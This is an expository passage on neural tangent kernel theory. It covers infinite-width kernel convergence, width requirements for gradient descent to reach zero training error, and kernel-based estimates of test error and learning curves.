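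To prove this, Jacot and colleagues add the sizes of the weights and activations in every layer to the distances they have moved, and call the total A(t). They show that the growth rate of A(t) is at most a polynomial in A(t), divided by the square root of the smallest hidden width. Over a fixed time, the growth therefore shrinks to zero as the hidden widths increase, so the weights and activations stay near their starting values, and so does the kernel.

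The theorems have three restrictions:

- The widths go to infinity in turn: the first hidden layer becomes infinitely wide, then the second, and so on. This simplifies the induction, because the lower layers already have their limiting kernel when the next layer grows, but it doesn't describe a real network whose layers have similar widths.
- The training time is fixed before the width grows. This leaves open the possibility that a network of any given width eventually drifts away from the limit.
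- The smoothness condition in the training theorem excludes ReLU. Jacot and colleagues thought it was probably unnecessary, and used ReLU in all their experiments.

Jacot and colleagues also proved that the limiting kernel is positive definite on the unit sphere if the network has depth at least 2, meaning at least one hidden layer, and the activation is not a polynomial. The Gram matrix of any distinct inputs on the sphere then has only positive eigenvalues, which a fixed kernel needs to fit any labels. The activation matters because the two-layer kernel on the sphere is a power series in x · x′, which has infinitely many terms if the activation is not a polynomial. A polynomial activation gives only finitely many features, so the Gram matrix becomes singular once there are more examples than features. Even when the kernel is positive definite, the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix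 can be tiny, and training along the corresponding eigenvector can be very slow.

As the network gets wider, the change in each hidden unit's activation during training shrinks to zero. The lower layers still contribute to learning, because many tiny changes add up at the output, but the features hardly change. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, call this a "lazy" regime. It fits poorly with the usual account of deep learning, in which hidden layers learn useful representations. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns that a theorem of this kind may explain convergence at large width without explaining feature learning.

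### Jacot and colleagues' experiments

Jacot and colleagues first measured the kernel for inputs on the unit circle. They fixed one input at (1, 0), moved the other around the circle, and compared networks of depth 4 and width 500 or 10,000, using ten random initialisations for each width. The average kernel was almost the same at both widths, but individual kernels varied more at width 500. They then trained the networks for 200 gradient steps to fit the function x₁x₂. The kernel grew noticeably at width 500 but hardly changed at width 10,000. This supports their explanation of why narrow networks converged quickly on MNIST.

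In another experiment, Jacot and colleagues trained networks of width 50 and 1,000 on four points of the circle for 1,000 steps. Across ten random initialisations, the mean and spread of the trained functions were close to the infinite-width prediction, even at width 50. This agreement is encouraging, but the task is very small, with two input dimensions and four labels. The prediction also used a limiting kernel estimated from a network of width 10,000, so the comparison was partly between finite networks.

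The limiting kernel also depends strongly on the initial scales. On the MNIST digits, raising β from 0.1 to 1 widened the gap between the two largest eigenvalues about tenfold, which made training harder.

### Finite widths, longer training and other architectures

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, gave a finite width that is enough to bring the kernel at initialisation close to its infinite-width limit. Their result covers ReLU networks with L hidden layers and inputs of length at most 1. If every hidden layer has width at least of order (L⁶/ε⁴) log(L/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ the kernel at initialisation is within (L + 1)ε of its limit. The layers can grow wide together, in any proportion.

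In Arora and colleagues' normalisation, the limiting kernel of a unit input with itself is L + 1, so ε is a relative error. For three hidden layers and an error of 10%, L⁶/ε⁴ is about 7 million units per layer, before including the logarithm and the unspecified constant. The bound is useful for showing that a finite width is enough, but it is probably far from tight, because random errors of order 1/√m would require a width of order only 1/ε².

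Arora and colleagues also compared the fully trained network with kernel regression. They multiplied the network's output by a small constant so that its random initial function contributed little to the final prediction. If the network is wide enough and trained for unlimited time, its prediction at any given test point is within ε of the prediction from kernel regression with the limiting NTK. The required width is polynomial in the number of examples n, the depth and 1/λ_min, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting Gram matrix.

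The kernel stays near its limit however long training runs. While it is near its limit, the errors shrink exponentially, so the weights travel only a finite total distance, and this keeps the kernel near its limit. *Wide neural networks* (2023) proves that, for a smooth non-polynomial activation and a positive λ_min, the network's outputs stay within order 1/√m of the infinite-width outputs at all times, up to logarithmic factors.

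Jacot and colleagues' induction assumes that each layer has its own weights, so it does not cover recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step of a sequence. Yang (2020), in *Tensor Programs II*, used a different method to prove that the kernel converges at initialisation for any composition of standard components, including convolutions, recurrent layers, batch normalisation and attention, the central operation of transformers.

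Yang writes the network's computation as a sequence of matrix multiplications and coordinate-by-coordinate nonlinearities. Suppose a weight matrix W turns a vector z into y = Wz. The gradient with respect to W is the product of z with the error signal propagated back from the output to y. W therefore contributes to the kernel the inner product of the vectors z at the two inputs, multiplied by the inner product of the corresponding error signals. If the network uses W several times, its contribution is the sum of these products over all pairs of uses. At large width the coordinates of each vector behave like independent draws from one distribution, so each inner product, divided by the width, converges to an expectation.

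In this calculation, the returning signals pass through the transposes of the same matrices that carried the input forward, but theorists had usually treated the transposes as independent of the original matrices. Yang proved that this shortcut gives the right kernel if the output weights have mean zero, are independent of all the other weights and appear nowhere else in the network. Otherwise it can fail, as in Yang's counterexample, where the output is a plain average of squared hidden values. The shortcut gives a mean of 0 for the returning signal, but the true mean is 2. Yang also computed the limiting kernels of a recurrent network, a transformer and a network with batch normalisation, and they agreed with simulations at widths from 64 to 8,192.

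Yang and Littwin (2021), in *Tensor Programs IIb*, proved for the same architectures that the kernel stays fixed during training. Their proof covers stochastic gradient descent on one example at a time, with steps of ordinary size, so the result doesn't depend on gradient flow. The number of steps and the dataset are held fixed as the width grows. A transformer therefore has a fixed kernel in the infinite-width limit, but the theorem gives no rate of convergence, so we can't use it to work out how wide a transformer must be to come close.

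### The remaining assumptions

All these versions of the result share five assumptions, in one form or another:

- Width: the hidden layers must be wide compared with what the depth, the dataset and the training time require. In practice, engineers often increase these together.
- Scaling: the factor 1/√m allows tiny movements to change the output. With 1/m instead, each hidden unit in the two-layer network would have to move by order 1 to change the output by order 1, and the kernel would change as well.
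- Random start: the limiting kernel is an average over independent random weights. Pretraining makes the weights depend on each other, so these theorems don't apply to fine-tuning.
- Small steps: the learning rate must stay below the stability threshold set by the kernel's largest eigenvalue. Gradient flow satisfies this automatically.
- Plain gradient descent: Yang and Littwin note that with momentum or weight decay, the limiting kernel generally changes from step to step. Adam rescales each weight's gradient to roughly unit size, which removes the factor 1/√m from the weight's movement unless the learning rate puts it back.

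## What does a fixed kernel prove about reaching zero training error?

If the kernel is fixed and its Gram matrix has only positive eigenvalues, the training error decays to zero exponentially. A real network has finite width and its kernel changes during training, so a proof must also show that the eigenvalues stay bounded away from zero throughout training. Du and colleagues found a way to prove this for two-layer ReLU networks, and many later results use some version of their argument.

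### The proof for two-layer networks

The network is the same one used above to count powers of m. Gradient flow trains only its hidden weights, on n unit-length inputs with bounded labels. K(t) is the Gram matrix at time t, r(t) is the vector of training errors, and λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting Gram matrix. The proof requires λ₀ to be positive and starts from the exact equation dr/dt = −K(t) r.

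1. Each entry of K(0) is an average over m random units, so in a wide network it lies close to its limit. A width of order (n²/λ₀²) log(n/δ) keeps the smallest eigenvalue of K(0) above ¾λ₀ with probability at least 1 − δ.
2. Suppose the smallest eigenvalue of K has stayed above λ₀/2 so far. Then d‖r‖²/dt = −2rᵀKr ≤ −λ₀‖r‖², so ‖r(t)‖² ≤ e^(−λ₀t) ‖r(0)‖².
3. Each unit's weight vector moves at a speed of at most √(n/m) ‖r(t)‖. Because ‖r(t)‖ shrinks exponentially, the total distance is finite, and no unit moves further than 2√n ‖r(0)‖/(λ₀√m).
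4. A unit that has moved a distance R can only have switched on or off at the input xᵢ if wⱼ · xᵢ started within R of zero, which has a probability below R. Over all n² entries, these switches change K by at most order n²R/δ. If R is below a small multiple of δλ₀/n², the smallest eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2.

The argument needs a proof by contradiction to avoid circularity, because the exponential decay assumes a bound on the eigenvalue and that bound relies on the decay. Suppose the smallest eigenvalue first falls to λ₀/2 at some time T. The errors were decaying until T, so no unit had moved further than the distance in step 3. If the network is wide enough for that distance to be below the limit in step 4, the eigenvalue at time T is still above λ₀/2, which is a contradiction. The eigenvalue therefore never falls to λ₀/2, and the error decays exponentially for as long as training runs.

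The width condition comes from comparing the two distances. The initial error ‖r(0)‖ is of order √(n/δ), so √m must exceed a multiple of n³/(λ₀²δ^1.5). Squaring this gives

m of order n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³).

The theorem's sufficient width is enormously larger than networks seem to need. For n = 1,000 and λ₀ = 0.01, n⁶/λ₀⁴ is 10²⁶ neurons, before the unspecified constant. Allowing a 10% chance of failure multiplies this by 1,000. The largest current models have about 10¹² parameters. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a network with one hidden layer and 1.2 million parameters fitted over 99% of 50,000 random labels. For that dataset, n⁶ alone is above 10²⁸. Du and colleagues expected this gap because they chose the simplest probability bounds to keep the proof clean.

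The theorem also holds for gradient descent with finite steps, at the same width, if the learning rate is of order λ₀/n². Reducing the error by a constant factor then requires on the order of n²/λ₀² steps, or 10¹⁰ in the example. According to *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (Zou and Gu, 2019), Wu and colleagues later reduced the step count to n/λ₀.

### What the smallest eigenvalue depends on

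The eigenvalue λ₀ depends on the training inputs and the architecture, but not on the labels. For this network, Du and colleagues proved that λ₀ is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel. Its size depends heavily on the closest pair of inputs.

Take two unit inputs at a small angle θ, and a pattern of labels that is +1 on one, −1 on the other and zero on every other example. From the closed form of the ReLU kernel, the strength of K along this pattern is

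½ − cos θ (π − θ)/(2π), or about θ/(2π),

and λ₀ can't be larger than that. Two images 1° apart therefore keep λ₀ below 0.003, however well spread the rest of the data is. The reason is that a network can only separate near-duplicates quickly through units that are active on one and not the other, and these make up a fraction θ/π of the total. Halving the angle roughly halves the ceiling on λ₀. If λ₀ falls with it, the width condition grows 16-fold.

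Zou and Gu proved that the smallest eigenvalue λ₀ is at least of order φ/n², where φ is the smallest distance between two inputs. With this bound, the width condition n⁶/λ₀⁴ becomes n¹⁴/φ⁴. Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar (2024) give upper and lower bounds on this eigenvalue when both layers train, in *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data*. For n points drawn uniformly from a sphere in d dimensions, it lies between about n^(−4/(d−1)) and n^(−2/(d−1)), ignoring logarithms. In three dimensions that is between 1/n² and 1/n, because many points on the sphere crowd together. In 101 dimensions the exponents are only −0.04 and −0.02, so the eigenvalue hardly falls as n grows.

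Adding an example cannot raise λ₀, since every label pattern on the old examples remains possible. Kim, Lozano and Yang (2020), in *A Revision of Neural Tangent Kernel-based Approaches for Neural Networks*, measured λ₀ on increasingly large samples of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found no increase. On real data, then, the condition n⁶/λ₀⁴ grows at least as fast as n⁶.

This is probably too pessimistic for ordinary labels, because λ₀ measures how fast the network learns the slowest pattern, whether or not the labels contain it. Near-duplicate images usually have the same label, so the training error has almost no component along the pattern that separates them, and the network doesn't have to learn it.

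### Deeper networks and smaller widths

Two groups extended the result to deep networks in late 2018. In *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018) proved that gradient descent and SGD reach zero training error in ReLU networks of any depth, if the width exceeds a polynomial in n, the depth L and 1/φ. Their main technical step was showing that signals and gradients in a random ReLU network do not grow or shrink exponentially with depth. They acknowledge that the polynomial is very large.

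Du, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*, studied smooth activations instead. Leaving out factors that depend on the data, the width sufficient for their proof is of order n⁴ 2^O(L) for a plain network and n⁴L² for a residual network, in which each layer adds a small correction to the output of the layer below. They took this difference to demonstrate the advantage of residual connections. Allen-Zhu and colleagues objected that plain ReLU networks also have a bound polynomial in L, so the exponential gap disappears for ReLU. The objection seems right, because proving that a larger width is sufficient for plain networks doesn't show that they need more neurons than residual ones.

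Zou and Gu give the width required by Allen-Zhu and colleagues' proof as n²⁴L¹²/φ⁸. They reduced it to n⁸L¹²/φ⁴ by proving a tighter lower bound on the gradient and a tighter upper bound on the length of the weights' path during training. With n = 1,000 examples, L = 3 hidden layers and φ = 0.1, the required width falls from about 5 × 10⁸⁵ to 5 × 10³³.

*Towards moderate overparameterization* (Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, 2019) improved on earlier results for shallow networks, with a condition on the number of parameters instead of neurons. For a two-layer network with a smooth activation, trained on n random points from a sphere in ℝᵈ, with n between d and order d², gradient descent reaches zero training error if the number of hidden weights, md, is at least of order n². The weights stay within a distance of order √n from their starting point, which is small compared with their initial length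 of about √(md). For ReLU networks, the condition rises to order n⁴/d². In the paper's experiments, a parameter count of order n was enough.

*On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent* (Nguyen, 2021) avoids counting the units that switch. The NTK's Gram matrix is a sum of one matrix per layer of weights, and none of these matrices has a negative eigenvalue. The Gram matrix's smallest eigenvalue is therefore at least that of the output layer's matrix, which contains the inner products between the last hidden layer's activations. The proof only has to show that these activations don't change too much. With standard initial weights, a two-layer ReLU network needs a width of order n². A deep one needs smaller initial output weights and a last hidden layer with a width of order n³, or somewhat more depending on the other widths, but all its other layers can be narrow. A width of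 n is enough for specially chosen initial weights, and *Global Convergence of Deep Networks with One Wide Layer* (2020) has a similar result for smooth activations.

The table compares the conditions for two-layer networks on random inputs, with all constants set to 1.

| Result | Activation | Order of the width m | For n = 1,000 and d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | ReLU | n⁶/λ₀⁴ | over 10¹⁹ |
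| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | ReLU | n⁴/d³ | 10⁶ |
| Nguyen | ReLU | n² | 10⁶ |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | Smooth | n²/d | 10⁴ |
| Minimum for a positive eigenvalue | Any | n/d | 10 |

The last row holds because the gradients for n examples can't be linearly independent with fewer than n trained weights, so the Gram matrix, the n × n table of their inner products, has at least one zero eigenvalue. Montanari and Zhong, and separately Bombari and colleagues, came within logarithmic factors of this minimum of n weights. As Karhadkar and colleagues describe these results, about n parameters are enough to keep the smallest eigenvalue well above zero at initialisation, provided that the input dimension is at least of order √n. The loop also requires the eigenvalue to stay well above zero as the weights move during training.

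Nguyen's shortcut also has a drawback. The proof relies only on the output layer's contribution, so it would work almost unchanged if training the hidden layers achieved nothing. Allen-Zhu and colleagues had kept the output layer fixed for a related reason. In some settings, training all the layers amounts to training only the last one, which is a convex problem and may not reflect what deep networks can do.

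Showing that weights with zero training error exist is much easier than showing that gradient descent finds them. Chen and Moore (2025), in *Zero loss guarantees and explicit minimizers for generic overparametrized Deep Learning networks*, construct such weights explicitly for generic data, without training. They also find that extra depth can hinder gradient descent in very wide networks, because the matrix of training gradients can lose rank.

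### Cross-entropy loss

The proof for two-layer networks relies on the squared loss. For two classes with labels y = ±1, cross-entropy is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−yf)), where f is the network's output. This loss approaches zero only as the outputs grow without bound.

Suppose there is one example with label 1, a fixed kernel value of 1 and an initial output of 0. Under the squared loss, the output converges to 1. Under the logistic loss, the output f follows df/dt = 1/(1 + e^f) and grows without limit, like log t, reaching 6.9 at time 1,000 and 13.8 at time 1,000,000. The weights grow with it, so in a network of fixed width they eventually leave any neighbourhood in which the kernel is close to its initial value. Step 3 of the proof fails because the total training signal over time is infinite.

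A guarantee is still possible for a finite training time or a chosen level of loss. Li and Liang proved one for two-layer networks before Du and colleagues' paper, and the width it requires grows polynomially as the target loss shrinks. For classification, a target loss above zero is enough. If the average loss over n training examples is below (log 2)/n, each example's loss is below log 2, so the network classifies them all correctly.

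Ji and Telgarsky proved that for two-layer ReLU networks the width need only grow with logarithms of n, if the classes are separable with a margin γ. Separability here means, roughly, that some unit-length combination of the limiting NTK's features has the correct sign and a magnitude of at least γ on every example. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) summarises the result as a width of order 1/γ⁸ and a training loss of order 1/(γ²T) after T steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

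Chen and colleagues extended this result to deep ReLU networks in 2021, and Li, Guo and colleagues have since reduced the required width by a factor of L⁶. The newer proof shows why λ₀ isn't needed. It compares the trained weights W(t) with a reference network W̄ near the starting point that already has a low loss. A wide network is almost linear in this region, so each step of size η satisfies

‖W(t+1) − W̄‖² ≤ ‖W(t) − W̄‖² − η loss(W(t)) + 3η loss(W̄).

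As long as the current loss is more than three times the loss at the reference weights W̄, each step moves the weights closer to W̄. Summing over T steps shows that the average loss is at most ‖W(0) − W̄‖²/(ηT) + 3 loss(W̄). A margin of γ guarantees that a suitable W̄ exists at a distance of order 1/γ from W(0), up to logarithmic factors. The guaranteed rate is therefore 1/T rather than exponential, but the Gram matrix's small eigenvalues, which correspond to slow directions of training, matter only if the labels have components in those directions.

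The width in Li, Guo and colleagues' theorem is of order L¹⁶/γ⁸. With three hidden layers and a margin of 0.1, that is about 4 × 10¹⁵, far from practical. The logarithmic dependence on n also depends on an assumption about the labels. If the limiting kernel fits the labels exactly with a function of norm ‖f‖, the margin is at least 1/‖f‖, but for badly matched labels ‖f‖ can be as large as √(n/λ₀). Then 1/γ⁸ becomes n⁴/λ₀⁴, or 10²⁰ in the earlier example with n = 1,000 and λ₀ = 0.01. The required width therefore grows logarithmically with n for labels that suit the kernel, but polynomially for random ones.

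For regression, *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also drops the usual assumptions on the Gram matrix. It covers deep ReLU networks whose width is polynomial in L, n and d.

### Convergence while the kernel changes

The exponential decay in step 2 doesn't need a constant kernel. For the squared loss C = ½‖r‖², the gradient satisfies ‖∇C‖² = rᵀKr, so

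‖∇C‖² ≥ 2λ_min(K) C.

If λ_min(K) stays above μ > 0, this becomes the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality, ‖∇C‖² ≥ 2μC. A loss that satisfies it can be non-convex and have many minima, but the loss is zero wherever the gradient is zero. Under gradient flow, the loss falls at least as fast as e^(−2μt) and the weights travel at most √(2C(0)/μ), so the inequality only needs to hold within that distance of the starting point. K can change by any amount as long as its smallest eigenvalue stays above μ.

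In the two-weight model y = w₁w₂x, training from the weights (0.5, 0.5) raises the kernel from 0.5 to 2, so a fixed-kernel theorem doesn't apply. The PL inequality still holds along the whole path with μ = 0.5, which guarantees that the loss falls at least as fast as e^(−t).

Liu, Zhu and Belkin developed this view for neural networks. Wang (2026), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, credits them with showing that over-parameterised networks satisfy a PL condition outside certain singular regions. This condition is weaker than requiring a constant kernel, but using it still requires a proof that the kernel's smallest eigenvalue stays bounded away from zero. The proof usually makes the network so wide that the weights hardly move, so in practice the PL argument has often been limited to networks whose kernel is nearly constant.

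Wang tries to avoid this by letting μ differ from step to step. With smooth (analytic) activations and one block of the network wider than n times the output dimension, the Gram matrix has a positive smallest eigenvalue at almost every setting of the weights. Wang shows that gradient descent from almost any starting point avoids the exceptional settings, so each step lowers the loss until the gradient is small. The theorem covers multi-layer transformers and doesn't require the weights to stay near their initial values.

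The trade-off is a weaker conclusion. Gradient descent reaches a region where the gradient is below a chosen tolerance, but a small gradient implies a small loss only if the eigenvalue isn't also tiny there, and the theorem doesn't rule out the eigenvalue shrinking during training. The required width is also still large, since a million examples with 1,000 outputs each would need a block of a billion units.

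Other work doesn't use the kernel. An earlier result shows that if the initial units of a network with one very wide hidden layer densely cover the space of possible weights, gradient flow can converge only to a global minimum. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (2026) extends this to the smooth activations GELU and SiLU and to a single attention layer. *When Both Layers Learn* (2026) proves that a ReLU network with just two hidden units converges exponentially after a short initial phase, with a number of examples proportional to d, provided the labels come from a linear function.

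### Fitting is not the same as predicting

Reaching zero training error does not imply good prediction. Du and colleagues' theorem requires only that the labels be bounded, so it covers random labels as well as true ones. Their experiments used random labels, drawn from a Gaussian, for 1,000 random points in 1,000 dimensions. Wider networks converged faster, with fewer units switching and weights moving less, as the theory predicts. None of these networks could have predicted a new point's label better than guessing, because the labels had no relation to the inputs.

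The margin γ depends on the labels, and Li, Guo and colleagues use it to bound the test error as well as the training loss. Allen-Zhu and colleagues note that networks in the kernel regime generalise at least as well as the NTK, which is useful only if the NTK's features suit the labels.

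## What does a fixed kernel predict about error on new data?

Du and colleagues' convergence theorem holds for random labels as well as true ones, so any result about prediction has to take the labels into account. Theorists have derived upper bounds on the test error that hold for almost every training set, though they can be far above the actual error. They have also derived estimates of the average test error, which can be very accurate but don't guarantee anything about a particular training set.

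### An upper bound that depends on the labels

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* proves a bound for the two-layer ReLU network in Du and colleagues' theorem, with labels between −1 and 1, small initial weights and a very large width. After enough training, with high probability, the test error is at most

√(2 yᵀK⁻¹y / n),

plus a term that shrinks as 1/√n up to logarithms. Here y is the list of labels and K is the limiting Gram matrix. The error can be any loss between 0 and 1 that changes no faster than the network's output. The width m doesn't appear in the bound, and we can compute yᵀK⁻¹y before training anything.

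The bound depends on how far training moves the weights. If the initial output is zero, training changes the weights of the linearised network by JᵀK⁻¹y. Because K = JJᵀ, the squared length of this change is yᵀK⁻¹JJᵀK⁻¹y = yᵀK⁻¹y, so the trained weights lie within a distance B = √(yᵀK⁻¹y) of their starting point. The networks within that distance have a Rademacher complexity of about B/√(2n), and the test error is at most the training error, which is zero here, plus twice this complexity. This avoids the problem that Zhang and colleagues found with Rademacher complexity, because the bound covers only networks within the distance that gradient descent moves the weights to fit these labels.

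The squared norm of the kernel's exact fit is yᵀK⁻¹y = Σⱼ (vⱼ · y)²/λⱼ. It is small when the labels lie along eigenvectors vⱼ with large eigenvalues λⱼ. For labels y = (u · x)ᵖ, where p is 1 or any even number, *Fine-Grained Analysis* proves that √(yᵀK⁻¹y) is at most 3p‖u‖ᵖ, however many examples there are. With p = 1 and ‖u‖ = 1, the main term of the generalisation bound is at most 3√(2/n), which falls to 0.1 at n = 1,800. The result excludes odd powers above 1 because this kernel's power series contains only the first power and the even powers of x · x′.

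Random labels of ±1 have an average squared component of 1 along every eigenvector, so the average of yᵀK⁻¹y is Σⱼ 1/λⱼ. The diagonal entries of K are all ½, so its eigenvalues add up to n/2. The sum of their reciprocals is smallest when they are all equal, so the average is at least 2n. The bound is then typically 2 or more, which puts no useful limit on a loss that can't exceed 1.

The extreme case is a training set whose inputs are all orthogonal to each other. The kernel is zero between orthogonal inputs, so K is half the identity matrix, and every pattern of ±1 labels gives yᵀK⁻¹y = 2n and a bound of exactly 2. This holds even when every label is 1, which looks easy to learn. The high bound is reasonable there, because this kernel predicts 0 for any new input orthogonal to all the training inputs.

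On pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR, true labels lay mostly along the top eigenvectors, while random labels spread almost evenly over all of them. This also explains why networks take longer to fit random labels. The bound and the measured test error rose together as the share of random labels grew.

The agreement is in the trend, but the bound's values are much less useful when labels are noisy. Flipping each ±1 label with 10% probability adds noise of variance 0.36, which adds at least 0.72n to the average of yᵀK⁻¹y. The bound is then typically above 1.2, however simple the true labels are. Belkin and colleagues' objection to norm-based bounds also applies here.

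### An objection to the small initial weights

The theorem requires the initial weights to have a standard deviation of at most order λ₀δ/n, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. Kim and colleagues object that this scale shrinks as the dataset grows. They argue that the network's outputs must therefore shrink towards zero even after training, so the network can't fit labels of a fixed size. Their argument has a gap because it assumes that the trained weights are independent of the random output signs aⱼ, but training moves each unit's weights in a direction that depends on that unit's sign.

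Their repair is still useful. It keeps the initial scale constant and replaces the labels y in the bound with y − f₀(X), the difference training has to fit. The random initial outputs then act like extra label noise. In the orthogonal example, with standard Gaussian weights, they raise the average of the quantity under the square root from 4 to 6. Training the difference between two identical copies of the network, so that the output starts at zero, should avoid both a small initial scale and the extra noise.

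### Estimating the average error

The eigenvectors of a Gram matrix depend on the particular training inputs. Their counterparts for the whole data distribution are the kernel's eigenfunctions φᵢ, which satisfy

E k(x, x′) φᵢ(x′) = λᵢ φᵢ(x),

where E averages over random inputs x′. The eigenfunctions are orthogonal and have a mean square of 1. We can write the target function as f* = Σᵢ cᵢφᵢ, so that cᵢ² is the part of its variance that lies along φᵢ.

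Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, used these quantities to estimate the average test error as a function of n. They reached the same formula in two ways: by approximating the effect of adding one example at a time, and by the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, put the theory in a simpler form. They define the learnability Lᵢ of an eigenfunction by using φᵢ itself as the target and taking the average inner product of the prediction with φᵢ. It is 0 if the kernel learns nothing about φᵢ and 1 if it learns φᵢ completely. Their estimate is

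Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ), where κ is the positive solution of n = Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) + nρ/κ.

Here ρ is the ridge penalty, which is zero for an exact fit. The number κ acts as a cutoff that falls as n grows. The kernel learns eigenfunctions with eigenvalues well above κ and misses those with eigenvalues well below it.

The equation for κ comes from a conservation law. With no ridge, kernel regression turns a target function f into the prediction k(x, X)K⁻¹f(X). Applying this operation twice gives the same result as applying it once, so it is a projection, and its range has n dimensions, one for each training input. The trace of a projection equals the dimension of its range, so the learnabilities add up to n. Raising one eigenvalue therefore increases the learnability of its eigenfunction only by lowering the learnability of the others, so no kernel can learn every eigenfunction well.

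The average test error is then

E₀ × [Σᵢ (1 − Lᵢ)² cᵢ² + τ²], with E₀ = n/(n − Σᵢ Lᵢ²),

where τ² is the variance of the label noise, which is also present in the test labels. The sum is the part of the target that the average prediction misses. The factor E₀ is always above 1, and it accounts for the variation between predictions from different training sets.

For a kernel with 100 equal eigenvalues, no ridge, no noise and 25 examples, the learnabilities add up to 25, so each is 0.25, and E₀ = 25/(25 − 100 × 0.25²) = 1.33. The error is 1.33 × 0.75² = 0.75 of the target's variance, whatever the target. We should expect this, because 25 examples determine 25 of the 100 dimensions and leave 75 unknown.

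If ten of the eigenvalues are instead 100 times larger than the other 90, the equation for κ gives those ten a learnability of 0.95 each and the rest 0.17 each, which again adds up to 25.

| Kernel | Where the target lies | Learnability | Error, as a share of the target's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 equal eigenvalues | Anywhere | 0.25 | 75% |
| 10 large, 90 small | Among the 10 | 0.95 | 0.4% |
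| 10 large, 90 small | Among the 90 | 0.17 | 129% |

In the last row, the kernel has a higher error than always predicting 0, because it wrongly fits the target as a combination of the ten functions it favours. Simon and colleagues show that when the target is an eigenfunction with a small enough eigenvalue, the error starts rising with the first training example.

Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, use "task-model alignment" to mean the match between target and kernel, measured by the share of the target's variance that lies in the top eigenfunctions. A two-layer NTK has nearly the same eigenvalues on MNIST images of 0s and 1s as on images of 8s and 9s. But the labels of the 0s and 1s lie much more in the top eigenfunctions, and the error on that task falls faster with more examples.

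### Spectral bias

Kernel regression learns eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues from fewer examples, just as gradient descent fits them in less time. This is called spectral bias, and for common kernels it favours smooth functions. For example, when inputs are spread evenly around a circle and the kernel depends only on the angle between them, the eigenfunctions are sine and cosine waves. The eigenvalue for each frequency is the average, over all angles, of the kernel multiplied by the cosine wave of that frequency. If the kernel is largest at small angles, a slow wave hardly changes where the kernel is large, so its eigenvalue is large. A fast wave changes sign several times in that range, so the positive and negative contributions mostly cancel and its eigenvalue is small.

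On a sphere in d dimensions the eigenfunctions are polynomials. There are about dᵖ/p! of degree p, all with the same eigenvalue. Bordelon and colleagues checked numerically that the NTK's total weight on each degree stays roughly constant as d grows, so each eigenvalue of degree p is of order d⁻ᵖ. Learning the degree-p part of a target then takes on the order of dᵖ/p! examples. For d = 100, that is 100 examples for the linear part, 5,000 for the quadratic part and about 170,000 for the cubic part. A kernel trained on 1,000 examples would learn the linear part well but almost none of the cubic part.

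The upper bound scales in the same way. On this sphere, u · x is typically about ‖u‖/√d in size, so ‖u‖ must be about √d for (u · x)ᵖ to have outputs of order 1. The bound 3p‖u‖ᵖ is then of order d^(p/2), and n must be of order dᵖ to make the error small. For some targets, such as the parity of d bits, such kernels need exponentially many examples in d.

Training time and dataset size both limit which eigenfunctions a network learns. Nakkiran and colleagues found that networks stopped after the same number of steps have nearly the same test error whatever the size of the training set, unless the set is so small that they have already fitted it. Simon and colleagues explain this finding using the two limits. Stopping early acts much like a ridge penalty. While the penalty is large, the equation for κ reduces to κ ≈ ρ, which does not depend on n. After longer training, the amount of data determines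 the cutoff, and only more examples can lower it.

### Why power-law spectra give power-law learning curves

Suppose that λᵢ is proportional to i^(−b) and cᵢ² to i^(−a), with a and b both above 1. The learnabilities are close to 1 until λᵢ falls to κ, which happens when i is of order κ^(−1/b), and beyond that they fall fast enough to add only a similar amount to the sum. With no ridge the sum is n, so κ is of order n^(−b), and the kernel learns roughly the first n eigenfunctions. The remaining error has two parts:

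- The eigenfunctions beyond the first n contribute the sum of i^(−a) over i > n, which is of order n^(−(a−1)).
- The first n aren't learned perfectly. For them 1 − Lᵢ is about κ/λᵢ, so they contribute κ² times the sum of i^(2b−a) over i < n. This is of order n^(−(a−1)) or n^(−2b), whichever is larger, apart from a logarithm when the two are equal.

The factor E₀ tends to a constant, so without noise the test error falls as n^(−min(a−1, 2b)), which is Bordelon and colleagues' result. If a and b are both 1.5, the exponent is 0.5, and halving the error takes four times as much data. The kernel's exponent b affects the rate only when the target is so smooth that a − 1 exceeds 2b. Otherwise the kernel affects the rate through its ranking of the eigenfunctions, which determines a.

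With nρ fixed at a positive value, κ shrinks only as 1/n. The kernel then learns roughly n^(1/b) eigenfunctions, and the exponent is smaller by a factor of b.

### How well does the formula match experiments?

Bordelon and colleagues compared the formula with trained networks as well as kernel regression. On polynomial targets in 30 dimensions, the test errors of a two-layer network with 10,000 hidden units and a four-layer network with 500 units per hidden layer lay on the predicted curve. The formula also matched NTK regression and a trained network on 8,000 MNIST images. Canatar and colleagues found similar agreement for a Gaussian kernel on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The test error of their two-layer network with 50,000 hidden units followed the predicted curve up to a certain number of examples, beyond which the network's finite width added error. In one experiment by Simon and colleagues,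 the agreement was still good at a width of only 20.

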